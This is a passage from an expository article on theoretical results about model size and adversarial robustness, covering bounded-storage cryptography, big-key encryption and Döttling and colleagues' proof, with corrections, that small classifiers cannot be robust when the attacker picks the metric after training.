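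The new scheme's drawback is the amount of communication it requires. If the honest parties can store n bits and the opponent can store m, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to m/n². If n is a million and m is 10^15, that ratio is 1,000. Dodis and colleagues proved that the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as the square root of m/n².

The bounded-storage model has two versions, which earlier papers often treated as one. In the traditional version, the opponent can use any amount of memory while processing the broadcast but can keep only a limited amount of data afterwards. In the streaming version, the opponent's memory is limited throughout. Some newer encryption schemes, based on Raz's work on learning parities, are secure only in the streaming version.

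*Cryptography in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (2005) describes protocols for two parties who do not trust each other, including one that lets a party commit to a hidden value and reveal it later. Honest parties need no quantum memory, but cheating requires storing at least half of the quantum bits sent.

### Making the secret key long

In the schemes above, the long string is public and the key is short. Cryptographers later made the secret key long to protect it from theft. Malware may be able to read everything on a computer, but it may not be able to send out a terabyte unnoticed. Two groups independently introduced this setting, called bounded retrieval, in 2006. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, designed a version meant for practical use.

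To encrypt a message, the sender picks a short random string R and applies a hash function (a fast function whose outputs look random) to get a list of, say, 500 positions in the long key. The sender reads the bits at those positions and hashes them together with R to produce an ordinary 128-bit key, which encrypts the message. The sender includes R with the encrypted message, so a receiver with the same long key can read the same 500 bits. Encryption stays fast because it reads only a tiny part of the long key.

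An opponent who has stolen part of the long key must guess all 500 bits. If the key is a terabyte long and the opponent has stolen a tenth as much information, the chance of success is about 2^−274.

As with the inner product, malware can steal something more useful than individual key bits. Suppose it can send out half as many bits as the key contains. If it sends half of the key's bits unchanged, the opponent gets each selected bit right 75% of the time. The opponent can do better by preparing a list of strings spread evenly over all possible keys and having the malware send only the number of the string closest to the real key. With the best list, that string agrees with the key at about 89% of positions. Bellare and colleagues proved that no strategy does much better. Even with this strategy, the chance of getting 500 bits right is only about 2^−84.

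Unlike the broadcast ciphers, this scheme is secure only if the opponent's computing time is limited. An extractor alone could produce only a limited number of short keys before it used up the long key's min-entropy. Hashing lets the sender encrypt any number of messages with the same long key, but the messages stay secret only from opponents who cannot compute the hash function too many times. The main proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are truly random. Bellare and colleagues give a less efficient scheme that relies instead on a different assumption about the hash function.

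The theft must also happen before the sender chooses the positions, because malware still active afterwards could look up the 500 bits. The learner of a small model likewise has to choose what to keep before the attack.

Later work made big-key encryption faster and extended it to public keys. Bellare and Dai (2017) reduced the number of times a scheme must access the long key by having it read blocks instead of single bits. *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022) describes public-key systems with a short public key and a very long secret key. Decryption uses small parts of the secret key, and the ciphertext determines which parts. A classifier that had to decrypt arbitrary ciphertexts of this kind would need to be large enough to hold enough of the secret key. One way to make this precise is key-knowledge security, which guarantees that anyone who can tell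 encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 has enough information to recover the whole secret key.

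## What task defeats small models when the attacker's metric is unknown during training?

Döttling and colleagues used encryption with very long secret keys to build a classification task. A small model can solve the task robustly if the learner knows the attacker's metric, but not if the attacker chooses the metric after training.

### Why the right metric is uncertain

A designer usually has to choose a metric before training. With Euclidean distance, a budget large enough to include slight shifts and rotations would also allow many obvious changes. Döttling and colleagues point to experiments in which attackers broke a defence by switching to another metric.

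Researchers have not settled on a better metric since. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that pixel-based distances remain in wide use even though their relationship to human perception "is not straightforward". An alternative is to compare images through the internal features of a trained neural network. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), such metrics can match human judgements of similarity well, but attackers can fool them with small changes to the images.

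Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, also observe that designers want classifiers that resist natural or imperceptible changes but often train against simpler sets of changes, partly because they have to specify the set explicitly.

In Döttling and colleagues' model, the learner knows a class of metrics but not which one the attacker will use.

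### Protected features

An input in their task is a list of n features. The ordinary Hamming metric adds 1 to the distance for every feature that differs. A weighted Hamming metric gives each feature i its own weight wᵢ, so the distance between x and x′ is

the sum of wᵢ over all positions i where xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ.

The attacker must keep this distance below 1.

Döttling and colleagues need only two weights. They give each feature in a chosen set T a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 1/n, where n is the total number of features and |T| is the number in T. An attacker can change any group of features whose weights add up to less than 1, so the features in T are protected. The features outside T have a total weight of (n − |T|)/n, which is below 1 as long as T contains at least one feature, so the attacker can change all of them. With ten features, six of them in T, the attacker can replace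 the other four because their total weight is 0.4.

These metrics model imperceptible change only crudely. They count how many features differ but ignore the size of each difference, and in the main result the attacker can replace almost half of the input. They do represent the situation of a designer who doesn't know which parts of an input the attacker will leave unchanged.

### A version with three keys

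In the simplest version, an input consists of three encryptions of its label, each under a different secret key. T contains two of the three features, so the attacker can replace one encryption. For now, we assume the learner has all three keys.

If the model has room for all three keys, the classifier decrypts all three copies of the label and takes a majority vote. The attacker can corrupt only one copy, so the result is always correct. The copies form a repetition code like the one in the nine-bit toy task, except that the classifier needs a separate key to read each one.

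Suppose the model has room for only one key. A learner that knows T stores the key for a protected feature, and the classifier decrypts that feature. A learner that doesn't know T has to choose a key without this information. If it stores the second key, the attacker chooses the metric that protects the first and third features, and replaces the second with an encryption of the opposite label, at a distance of 1/3. The other two features still contain the correct label, but the classifier cannot decrypt them, so it gives the wrong answer. To find out which key the model contains, the attacker can replace each feature in turn and see which replacement changes the classifier's answer.

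In this version, the learner has little reason to store only one key, because ordinary keys are short and a model could easily hold all three. The learner might also store part of each key, or a digest of all three that still allows decryption.

### The full task

The full version has n features and uses public-key encryption. The designer of the task generates n pairs of keys, each with a short public key and a secret key of ℓ bits, where ℓ is much larger than n or λ. An input of class b is the list

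(Enc(pk₁, b), Enc(pk₂, b), …, Enc(pkₙ, b)),

where Enc(pkᵢ, b) is an encryption of the bit b under the i-th public key. Encryption uses fresh randomness each time, so a classifier can't recognise a label by comparing a new input with encryptions it has seen before. Each encryption takes about λ bits, however long the secret keys are, so an input takes about nλ bits.

Storing many of the secret keys takes a lot of space because each key is long. Bellare and colleagues designed their big-key scheme for people who share a secret key, but this task needs a public-key version. As Döttling and colleagues explain, the attacker must be able to produce inputs of either class while knowing only the short public keys.

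Making keys long would not by itself stop a learner from storing parts or digests of them. The usual definition of secure encryption assumes that the opponent knows nothing about the secret key, so it gives no guarantee once even a small part of the key has leaked. A scheme could have a terabyte-long key and still allow a shortcut that decrypts with a few kilobytes. Key-knowledge security rules out such shortcuts by requiring that any model that helps at all with decryption determine the whole key.

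For even n, the class of metrics contains one metric for every set T of n/2 + 1 features, so the attacker can replace up to n/2 − 1 features.

### Two robust classifiers

If the learner knows T, it picks any feature in T and stores that feature's number and secret key. The key takes ℓ bits and the number takes about log₂ n bits (14 bits when n is 10,000). The classifier decrypts that feature and outputs the result. Since the attacker cannot change the feature, the answer is always correct.

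If T is unknown during training, the learner can store all n secret keys, which takes nℓ bits. The classifier then decrypts every feature and takes a majority vote. More than half of the features are protected, so the correct label always wins. The same classifier works for any T the attacker chooses, as long as T contains more than half of the features.

The second classifier also shows that the altered input always determines the correct label, unlike in the nine-bit toy task at a budget of 5. The task is therefore fair, and if a small model fails, it fails because it lacks the information to read enough of the input.

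### The limit on small models

The theorem covers every efficient learner and classifier whose model is smaller than about nℓ/2 bits. If the classifier does noticeably better than guessing on unaltered inputs, an efficient attacker with query access can find a T and fool it. The attacker works out which features affect the classifier's answers and then chooses a T that leaves those features unprotected.

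The attacker alters inputs of one class so that the classifier assigns them to the other class almost as often as it does unaltered inputs of that other class. The difference between the two rates can be any γ greater than 0, and the attacker's running time grows polynomially in λ and 1/γ. For example, if a classifier correctly labels 99% of the unaltered inputs of each class and γ is 1%, the attacker makes it mislabel more than 98% of altered inputs.

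Döttling and colleagues distinguish two kinds of robustness. A strongly robust classifier keeps its accuracy under attack. A weakly robust one may become unreliable, but the attacker cannot make altered inputs pass for genuine inputs of the wrong class. For example, a system that detects suspicious inputs and refuses to label them could be weakly robust, even though an attacker could make it unusable by triggering refusals. The theorem shows that small models cannot achieve even weak robustness, which is a stronger failure than a loss of accuracy.

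For weak robustness, the limit of nℓ/2 bits is also close to the best possible. The attacker can replace only n/2 − 1 features, so a classifier that stores n/2 keys can read at least one unaltered feature. If it outputs the decrypted value when all n/2 decryptions agree and flips a coin otherwise, the attacker can never make it confidently wrong. A majority vote, which gives strong robustness, needs n − 1 keys, because with fewer the attacker could force a tie.

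The required model size differs by a factor of about n/2 between the known and unknown cases, and the task's designer can make this factor arbitrarily large by adding features. Together, the metrics in the class let the attacker replace any n/2 − 1 features, exactly as the ordinary Hamming metric over features would with a budget of n/2 − 1. The same attack would therefore also defeat small models under that single, fixed metric. Knowing T helps because the learner then knows which features the attacker will not change.

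### Unknown metrics and hostile ones

The theorem depends on the attacker choosing T after testing the finished model. If T were fixed before training but unknown to the learner, a much smaller model would be enough. Suppose the learner stored 40 randomly chosen keys. Slightly fewer than half of the features are unprotected, so the chance that all 40 keys belong to unprotected features is less than one in a trillion. A classifier that was given T along with the input could then decrypt a protected feature. Without T, a classifier could still be weakly robust by answering only when all 40 decryptions agree and flipping a coin otherwise. The 40 keys are useless against an attacker who chooses T after testing the model, because that attacker can pick a T that protects none of the 40 features.

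A learner could also discover the attacker's metric during training. Montasser and colleagues study learners that are not told which changes are allowed but can query an attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, a perfect oracle either confirms that no allowed change fools the classifier or returns one that does. They prove that such a learner can handle every possible set of allowed changes exactly when the family of candidate rules has a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the best learner can be forced to make when it sees examples one at a time and must predict each label before learning it.

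With such an oracle, a small model would be enough for the encryption task. The learner could submit a classifier that uses a single key. A successful attack would mean that key's feature is unprotected, and the learner would try another key. Since just over half of the features are protected, the learner would need about two tries on average. But this works only if T stays the same after training. Perfect oracles are also hard to obtain, because checking whether any allowed change fools a classifier is generally infeasible, even for simple sets of changes.

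Montasser and colleagues also consider a learner that updates its classifier after seeing each successful attack. In the encryption task, this learner could replace an exposed key with another. If the attacker kept the same T, the learner would soon reach a protected feature, although it would have to store the other keys outside the model. Döttling and colleagues allow no updates after training.

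### How a learner gets the keys

So far the learner has received the secret keys directly. An ordinary learner receives only labelled examples, and it could learn nothing useful from encrypted labels alone. Döttling and colleagues therefore attach a small piece of information about the keys to every input. They use secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces, called shares, so that anyone with enough shares can reconstruct it.

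The designer joins all the secret keys into one long string and cuts it into m blocks of λ bits, s₁ to sₘ. These blocks become the coefficients of a polynomial,

f(X) = s₁ + s₂X + s₃X² + … + sₘXᵐ⁻¹,

with arithmetic in a finite field of 2^λ elements, so that every value fits in λ bits. Each input carries a random point z and the value f(z), which together add 2λ bits. A polynomial with m coefficients is completely determined by its values at m different points. After m examples, the learner can almost certainly solve for the coefficients and read off all the keys.

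For example, if the two blocks are 3 and 5 and arithmetic is modulo 7, the polynomial is f(X) = 3 + 5X. One training example might contain the point 1 and the value 1, since 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. Another might contain the point 2 and the value 6, since 3 + 10 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 6. The value rises by 5 between the two points, so the second block is 5. Subtracting 5 from the value at point 1 gives −4, which is 3 modulo 7, so the first block is 3.

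New inputs also contain shares, but the robust classifiers ignore them. A single share reveals at most λ bits about the keys, far less than the length of one key. Döttling and colleagues state that adding shares does not make robust learning possible where it was impossible.

The shares are as artificial as the appended label in the tasks based on computing time. Unlike that label, they give an efficient learner everything it needs for robust classification, so the only obstacle is the size of the model.

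### The numbers

Döttling and colleagues suggest n = 10⁴ features, λ = 10³ and secret keys of ℓ = 10¹⁰ bits. They also introduce k, the number of features that the attacker may change, and set it to n/4. The metrics in this example therefore protect three quarters of the features, and the limit on model size is about kℓ bits. The sizes, with eight bits to a byte, are as follows:

| | Bits | Bytes |
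|---|---|---|
| One input (nλ) | 10⁷ | 1.25 megabytes |
| Model with one key (ℓ) | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 gigabytes |
| Limit as printed in the paper | 2.5 × 10¹² | 312.5 gigabytes |
| Limit for k = n/4 (kℓ) | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 3.1 terabytes |
| Limit when T has n/2 + 1 features (nℓ/2) | 5 × 10¹³ | 6.25 terabytes |
| Model with all keys (nℓ) | 10¹⁴ | 12.5 terabytes |

The printed limit of 2.5 × 10¹² bits is ten times too small for the paper's choice of k, since 2,500 × 10¹⁰ is 2.5 × 10¹³. The error understates the result, because any model below the printed limit is also below the corrected one. With the corrected figure, a robust model must be about 2,500 times larger when the attacker chooses the metric after training than when the learner knows it.

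These ratios do not depend on key length, but the practical burden of storing the keys does. With 1,000-bit keys, all 10,000 would fit into 1.25 megabytes, the size of a single input.

### Does the model have to contain the training data?

Döttling and colleagues conclude that, when the metric is uncertain, the only viable strategy is "to essentially include the entire training data in the model". Their own numbers don't support this if the training data are the labelled examples. The keys take 10¹⁴ bits in total and each share supplies 10³ bits of information, so the learner needs about 10¹¹ examples. At 10⁷ bits each, these take up 10¹⁸ bits, or 125 petabytes, which is 10,000 times the size of a model with all the keys. In general, the learner needs nℓ/λ examples of nλ bits each, or n²ℓ bits in total, which is n times the size of a model with all the keys.

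The claim is closer to the truth in the simplified setting, where the learner receives the keys instead of examples. Its input is essentially the nℓ bits of secret keys, and when T has size n/2 + 1, a robust model must be at least about half that long. The keys are random, so no learner can compress them. With ordinary examples, the model must still be large enough to hold about half of what the shares reveal, but it can discard the encrypted labels, which make up nearly all of the data.

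Döttling and colleagues add that a classifier of this kind fails to generalise beyond its training data. By contrast, the classifier that stores all n keys correctly labels inputs it has never seen, whether or not an attacker has altered them.

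## Why does the attack fool every efficient classifier with a small model?

The proof by Döttling and colleagues has to cover every small model that an efficient learner could write, including digests and mixtures of keys that nobody has thought of. It uses a special kind of encryption, which guarantees that any model that helps to decrypt a feature determines that feature's whole secret key. A small model can't determine many long keys, so the classifier can depend on only a few features. The attacker experiments on the classifier to find those features and then replaces them.

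### Why long keys are not enough

Long keys alone do not force a model to be large, because decryption may need only a small part of each key. For example, a scheme could append ten billion random bits that decryption never uses to an ordinary 1,000-bit key.

The big-key scheme of Bellare and colleagues avoids this problem because each message depends on 500 positions that could be anywhere in the key. But someone who lacks a small part of the key can still decrypt most messages. Suppose a model leaves out 0.1% of a terabyte key, or about eight billion bits. The classifier guesses any selected bits that are missing, so it gets each bit right with probability 0.9995 and all 500 right with probability 0.9995^500, or about 78%.

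That weakness matters little when the aim is to stop thieves who can copy only part of a key. Döttling and colleagues wanted an all-or-nothing guarantee because it lets them prove a limit on model size by counting whole keys.

### Key-knowledge security

The definition describes a game between two algorithms, a leaker and a distinguisher. The leaker is given the public and secret keys and writes a hint of any length. The distinguisher is given the hint, the public key and an encryption of a random bit, and guesses the bit. Its advantage is the difference between its probability of guessing correctly and 1/2.

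A scheme has key-knowledge security if, for every efficient leaker and distinguisher, there is an efficient procedure that recovers the secret key from the hint whenever the distinguisher does noticeably better than guessing. In symbols, the probability that

advantage > ε and the recovered string ≠ the secret key

must be negligible (smaller than one over any polynomial in λ, once λ is large enough). This must hold for every ε of the form one over a polynomial in λ. The procedure's running time can grow polynomially with λ and 1/ε. Cryptographers call such a procedure an extractor, but it has nothing to do with the randomness extractors used in broadcast ciphers.

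In the classification task, the learner is the leaker, the model is the hint, and the classifier can serve as the distinguisher. The definition doesn't restrict how the hint encodes the key.

### Building the encryption scheme

Döttling and colleagues build their scheme from two tools. One is a collision-resistant hash function, which shortens a string of ℓ bits to λ bits. No efficient algorithm can find two strings with the same hash, even though many such pairs exist. With ℓ = 10¹⁰ and λ = 1,000, an average of 2^9,999,999,000 strings share each hash.

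To create a key pair, the scheme picks a random ℓ-bit string z, which makes up almost all of the secret key, and puts the hash of z in the public key. The sender must then encrypt a bit so that only someone who knows a string with that hash can read it.

The other tool, laconic conditional disclosure of secrets, provides this. Döttling and three other cryptographers published it in 2019. A receiver publishes a short commitment to a long string, which fixes the string. A sender then encrypts a message that the receiver can read only if the committed string meets a given condition. "Laconic" means that the commitment and the encrypted message stay short however long the string is. In the big-key scheme, the condition is that the string has the published hash. The public key contains the hash, the commitment and some short public settings, so neither the public key nor the encrypted bits get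 longer as ℓ grows.

The security proof uses a procedure, supplied with the disclosure protocol, that analyzes the distinguisher and produces a candidate string z′. If z′ does not have the right hash, the proof can replace the encrypted bit with a simulated encryption that contains no information about the bit, and the distinguisher's results will hardly change. Given the simulated encryption, the distinguisher can only guess the bit. So if it does noticeably better than guessing on the real encryption, z′ must usually have the right hash.

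We still have to show that z′ is the original z and not another string with the same hash. Whoever runs this experiment chose z, so they know it. If z′ were different, they would have found two strings with the same hash, which the hash function makes infeasible.

The protocol uses a method from *Distinguisher-dependent simulation in two rounds and its applications*, by Jain, Kalai and colleagues. In many security proofs, the same simulator must fool every distinguisher. In this method, the simulator can run the particular distinguisher it has to fool and learn from its outputs. Similarly, the attacker learns what the model contains by observing the classifier's outputs on altered inputs.

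According to Döttling and colleagues, either of two standard assumptions is enough to build the scheme. The first, decisional Diffie–Hellman, is that in certain mathematical groups with a generator g, someone who sees gᵃ and gᵇ cannot efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random element of the group. The second, learning with errors, is that no efficient algorithm can tell the results of linear equations with small random errors from random numbers.

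### Finding the sensitive features

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label inputs of class 0 as class 1. The attacker knows the public keys, so it can encrypt any bit in any feature. It proceeds as follows:

1. Make many inputs in which every feature encrypts 1, submit them, and estimate how often the classifier outputs 1.
2. Make the same kind of inputs, but with feature 1 encrypting 0, and estimate the rate again.
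3. If the rate has hardly moved, call feature 1 insensitive and leave it encrypting 0 in all later tests. If the rate has moved, call it sensitive and change it back to 1.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature in turn.

Each estimate is off by at most δ, and "hardly moved" means that the two estimates differ by less than 3δ. The true rate therefore changed by less than 5δ.

At the end, every sensitive feature encrypts 1 and every insensitive feature encrypts 0, and the classifier still outputs 1 almost as often as it did at the start. The attacker can produce such an input from a genuine input of class 0 by replacing the sensitive features with new encryptions of 1. The classifier therefore labels the altered input as class 1 almost as often as it does a genuine input of class 1. The attacker chooses a metric that protects only insensitive features, so all of these replacements are within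 the budget.

The attacker must leave the insensitive features changed while testing the others. Suppose a classifier has three keys and takes a majority vote. Changing any one of the three features leaves the vote at two to one, so an attacker who tested each feature separately would call all three insensitive and have nothing to replace. But if the first feature stays changed, changing either of the others reverses the vote. The attacker therefore marks those two as sensitive, and replacing both is enough to determine the majority, whatever the third feature is.

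Whether a feature counts as sensitive can thus depend on the order of the tests. A classifier may hold the key for a feature that the attacker labels insensitive. The attack succeeds as long as the classifier gives the wrong answer on the final combination.

### An example with five features

Take n = 5, so that every metric in the class protects three features. The classifier has keys 1 and 2. It decrypts those two features, outputs the result if they agree, and flips a coin if they don't. The attacker begins with inputs whose features all encrypt 1:

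| Feature being tested | Features encrypting 0 | Decrypted bits | How often the output is 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1, 1 | 100% | Starting rate |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 50% | Sensitive |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 0 | 50% | Sensitive |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 1 | 100% | Insensitive |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 1 | 100% | Insensitive |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1 | 100% | Insensitive |

The attacker sets T to features 3, 4 and 5. It takes a genuine input of class 0 and replaces features 1 and 2 with encryptions of 1. Each replacement adds 1/5 to the distance, for a total of 0.4, well below the limit of 1. The classifier decrypts two 1s and outputs 1 with complete confidence.

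A classifier with all five keys decrypts 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 from the same altered input. The majority is 0, which is correct.

If the two-key classifier had a third key and still answered only when all its decryptions agreed, the attacker would find three sensitive features. That would leave only two features to protect, too few for T, so the attacker would have to give up. If the classifier instead took a majority vote among its three keys, the attacker would still win by replacing features 2 and 3 and protecting features 1, 4 and 5.

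### Why a small model has few sensitive features

The attack works in general only if at most n/2 − 1 features are sensitive, since every metric protects n/2 + 1 features. The proof shows that a small model cannot have more sensitive features than this.

Suppose feature 7 is sensitive, meaning that changing only the bit it encrypts noticeably changes how often the classifier outputs 1. Someone can then use the classifier to help determine whether a particular ciphertext under public key 7 encrypts 0 or 1. They put the ciphertext in position 7, fill the other positions with their own encryptions under the public keys, and run the classifier. Its output gives them an advantage of at least δ.

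Key-knowledge security then implies that the entire secret key 7 can be recovered from the model. The same is true of the key for every other sensitive feature. If k + 1 features are sensitive, the model determines (k + 1)ℓ random bits.

A model at least λ bits shorter than the keys can determine them with probability at most 2^−λ, by the same guessing argument that limits an opponent in the bounded-storage model. Döttling and colleagues make the same point with Shannon's source coding theorem, which limits how far data can be compressed.

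A model of at most (k + 1)ℓ − λ bits therefore has at most k sensitive features, except with negligible probability. Setting k to n/2 − 1 gives the limit of about nℓ/2 bits.

This argument also applies to learners that combine keys. A learner might store only the sum modulo 2 of two ℓ-bit secret keys, which takes no more space than one key. If that sum helped the classifier decrypt the first key's feature, the recovery procedure could produce the first key. Adding the first key to the sum would then give the second, so ℓ bits would determine 2ℓ random bits, which is impossible. The sum therefore cannot help with decryption.

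An accurate classifier must have at least one sensitive feature. If it had none, the attacker's tests would end with every feature encrypting 0, which is an ordinary input of class 0. The classifier would output 1 on that input almost as often as on inputs of class 1, so it could hardly tell the classes apart even without an attack.

### Checking the proof

The paper gives two different versions of the attack, a correct one in the outline and one in the formal appendix that doesn't work. The theorem still holds once the appendix version is corrected.

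The appendix collects the insensitive features in a set J and then mistakenly replaces those features. In the five-feature example, the attacker would change features 3, 4 and 5, which the classifier never reads, so the classifier would still answer correctly. The attacker also sets T equal to J, so it would change the features that the metric protects. Replacing the features outside J instead fixes both problems.

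The printed attack also tests inputs of the wrong class. To make class 0 inputs look like class 1, the attacker must start with inputs of class 1, as described above, but the appendix starts with class 0. This matters for classifiers that treat the classes differently. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if features 1 and 2 both decrypt to 1. If the attacker starts from class 0, changing feature 1 has no effect, so the attacker would call it insensitive. Changing feature 2 as well would switch the output to 1, so the attacker would call only feature 2 sensitive. But replacing only feature 2 in a genuine input of class 0 wouldn't fool the classifier, because both features must decrypt to 1. The rest of the proof uses inputs of the correct class.

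An attacker who wants to cause errors in both directions must run the tests once for each class, and may find different sensitive features each time. The same metric can still be used for both classes, because every feature that is sensitive in either set of tests corresponds to a key that the model determines. There are therefore at most n/2 − 1 sensitive features across both sets of tests.

A subtler discrepancy is that the outline requires the probability that key recovery fails to be negligible, while the appendix allows it to be as large as ε. In the appendix, the security proof for the encryption scheme establishes only the weaker guarantee, but the proof of the main theorem concludes that the probability of a small model having too many sensitive features is negligible.

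That conclusion is correct but needs another step. The attacker never runs the recovery procedure, which appears only in the proof, so ε can be much smaller than δ without changing the attack. If a small model had n/2 or more sensitive features, then either recovery would fail for at least one of them, or the model would determine more random bits than it can hold. The first event has probability at most nε, and the second at most about 2^−λ. These bounds hold for every ε that is one over a polynomial in λ, provided λ is large enough. The probability of n/2 or more sensitive features is therefore smaller than one over any polynomial, and so negligible.

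Several other errors affect only the details:

- Each insensitive feature can change the classifier's output rate by up to 5δ, but the appendix adds up n such changes to get nδ instead of 5nδ. The attacker must make δ five times smaller, which takes 25 times as many queries.
- The recovery procedure uses the public keys as well as the model, and these contain a little information about the secret keys. The limit on model size should be lower by roughly their total length. If each public key had 10,000 bits, 10,000 of them would take up only 1% as much space as one secret key of 10¹⁰ bits.
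- The appendix's formula for a distinguisher's advantage gives 0 to one that is always right and 1 to one that always answers 0. The outline has the correct formula.
- The theorem assumes that the classifier's advantage over guessing is at least 1/2 + ε, which is impossible because the advantage can't exceed 1/2. The proof never uses this assumption.

The proof also has a gap for the version of the task where each input carries a share of the secret keys. The attacker cannot compute new shares from the public keys, so it can't make complete test inputs from scratch. But it can copy the share from the input it wants to alter into every test input. The proof then applies as before, with the share counted as 2λ extra bits of information in the model. The attacker would have to repeat the tests for each input and might choose a different metric each time, which the appendix permits.

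Döttling and colleagues posted the paper on 14 July 2020 and revised it the next day. As of July 2025, they had posted no later correction.

### How many queries the attack takes

The attack is efficient in the theoretical sense, but its guarantee requires very many queries. The appendix uses λ/δ² queries for each estimate. It sets δ just below γ/n, where γ is the permitted gap between how often the classifier gives a label to altered inputs and to genuine ones. With the paper's suggested values of n = 10⁴ and λ = 10³, and a γ of 0.1, δ is about 10⁻⁵ and each estimate takes about 10¹³ queries. The attacker can reuse each estimate in the next comparison, so it needs about n estimates, one per feature, for a total of about 10¹⁷ queries. At a million queries per second, that would take more than 3,000 years.

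Correcting the factor of five raises the number to

25λn³/γ² = 2.5 × 10¹⁸.

Doubling the number of features multiplies the cost by eight, and making γ ten times smaller multiplies it by 100.

Some of these queries make the estimates more certain than an attacker needs. With λ = 1,000, the chance that a given estimate is off by more than δ is at most 2e^−2000. An attacker who accepted a one-in-a-million chance of any such error among the 10,000 estimates could replace the factor of 1,000 with about 12, and would need about 80 times fewer queries.

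The attack takes so many queries mostly because δ is small, and the proof needs a small δ because a classifier might depend very slightly on thousands of features. Simpler classifiers are much easier to attack. Consider one that has 4,999 of the 10,000 keys and flips a coin unless all its decryptions agree. An attacker who knows this rule can change one feature at a time and submit 40 inputs for each. If the classifier has the key for the changed feature, it will almost certainly give at least one unexpected answer. Testing all 10,000 features takes 400,000 queries.

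The theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies lower bounds on the number of queries needed to cause at least half as many errors as the attacker could if it knew the classifier completely. The attacker has unlimited computing time and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training data or the learner's random choices.

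Their main tool is a counting argument. Each query has a yes-or-no answer, so q queries can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different ways of altering inputs. If each way works against only a small fraction of the classifiers the learner might have produced, the attacker needs many queries to find one that works. For a classifier that labels each point by its nearest training example, on a simple task with points on two parallel lines, they proved that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples. For a type of neural network on a task involving spheres, it must grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions.

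The same counting argument gives a lower limit for the encryption task. Suppose the learner chooses its 4,999 keys at random, and the classifier again flips a coin unless all its decryptions agree. To make the classifier wrong more than half the time, the attacker must replace all 4,999 of the corresponding features. The metrics allow only 4,999 changes, so the attacker has to identify the exact set of keys among about 2^9,993 possibilities, which takes roughly 10,000 queries. An attacker without query access would have to guess the set.

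Any attack that works against every small model therefore needs at least about 10⁴ queries at this size, while the corrected proof guarantees success with 2.5 × 10¹⁸ queries. The 400,000-query search uses about 40 times the lower limit, but it works only because the attacker knows how the classifier combines its decryptions.

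## Can small models fail when the metric is known in advance?

In Döttling and colleagues' task, the attacker must test the finished model before choosing a metric. In 2022, Garg and colleagues built a task in which the learner knows the metric and the budget from the start. The attacker defeats every small model with the same kind of random changes, without querying it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

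### The theorem

In the theorem, λ is the security parameter, n is roughly the length of an input, and α and β are model sizes in bits. n, α and β can be any polynomials in λ with n < α < β. Garg and colleagues give the example n = λ^0.1, α = λ⁵ and β = λ¹⁰.

Part 1 is about the learner's computing time. There is a task for which:

- a learner with unlimited time can be robust with a model of about λ bits;
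- an efficient learner needs about α bits just to label unaltered inputs correctly;
- an efficient learner needs about β bits to be robust.

Part 2 is about the attacker's computing time. There is another task for which:

- a model of constant size is robust against every efficient attacker;
- a model must have about α bits to be robust against attackers with unlimited time, however powerful the learner is.

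The example exponents show how far apart the quantities can grow, but they do not describe a realistic task. With λ = 1,000, n is about 2, α is 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) and β is 10³⁰ bits. With exponents of 2 and 4 instead, α would be 125 kilobytes and β would be 125 gigabytes.

### A label that depends on a long string

In the simplest version of the first task, an input is a random string x, and its label is the inner product modulo 2 of x with a hidden string P of α bits. This function served as an extractor in the bounded-storage model. Each training example gives one linear equation in the bits of P, so an efficient learner can solve for P after slightly more than α examples and store it.

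With a much shorter model, the classifier can do little better than guess. Suppose P is truly random and the model has α/2 bits. Except with probability 2^(−α/4), P still has at least α/4 bits of min-entropy given the model, so its inner product with a new x is almost a fair coin flip to the classifier. The classifier is like an adversary who stored half of a broadcast and only later learned which bits mattered.

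A learner with unlimited time is no better off here, because nobody can compress a random string. To separate such learners from efficient ones, Garg and colleagues generate P from a λ-bit seed with a pseudorandom generator. A learner with unlimited time can try every seed and store the one that fits the data, but an efficient learner cannot find the seed, and the proof shows it cannot find any other short model either.

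Suppose an efficient learner could write a model of at most α/2 bits with an error rate below 1/3. We could then test whether a given string came from the generator by labeling random inputs with the string, training the learner on them, and trying the model on new inputs. The model would be wrong about half the time if the string were truly random, but less than a third of the time if it came from the generator. A secure generator passes every efficient test, so no such learner exists. The same argument rules out any error rate noticeably below 1/2.

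This test runs the classifier as well as the learner, so the result covers only systems in which both are efficient. If the classifier had unlimited time, an efficient learner could store a short random fingerprint of P, and the classifier could search for the seed that matches it.

In this version, x is as long as P, so the model takes up no more space than a single input. Garg and colleagues shorten the inputs with Vadhan's sampler. Each input contains a short random string u, which selects a few positions in P, and a string x with one bit for each selected position. The label is the inner product of x with the selected bits. If P has min-entropy equal to a quarter of its length, the selected bits almost certainly have min-entropy of at least a fifth of their length, which is enough to hide the label. P can then be longer than an input by any polynomial factor.

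### A second string for robustness

The full task adds a hidden string Q of β bits and a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code, which works like the secret sharing in Döttling and colleagues' task. The k symbols of a message are the coefficients of a polynomial, and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at n points. An efficient decoder can correct up to (n − k)/2 wrong values. Each symbol has about log λ bits, and the ratio R = k/n must be less than 1/3.

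An input has four parts:

([u₁], [u₂], m, Enc(m) + Q(u₂)).

Here m is a random message, Enc(m) is its codeword, and Q(u₂) is the part of Q that the sampler selects with u₂. Adding Q(u₂) masks the codeword, like a one-time pad. The square brackets stand for a separate error-correcting code, strong enough that the attacker cannot change u₁ or u₂. The label is the inner product of m with P(u₁), the part of P selected with u₁.

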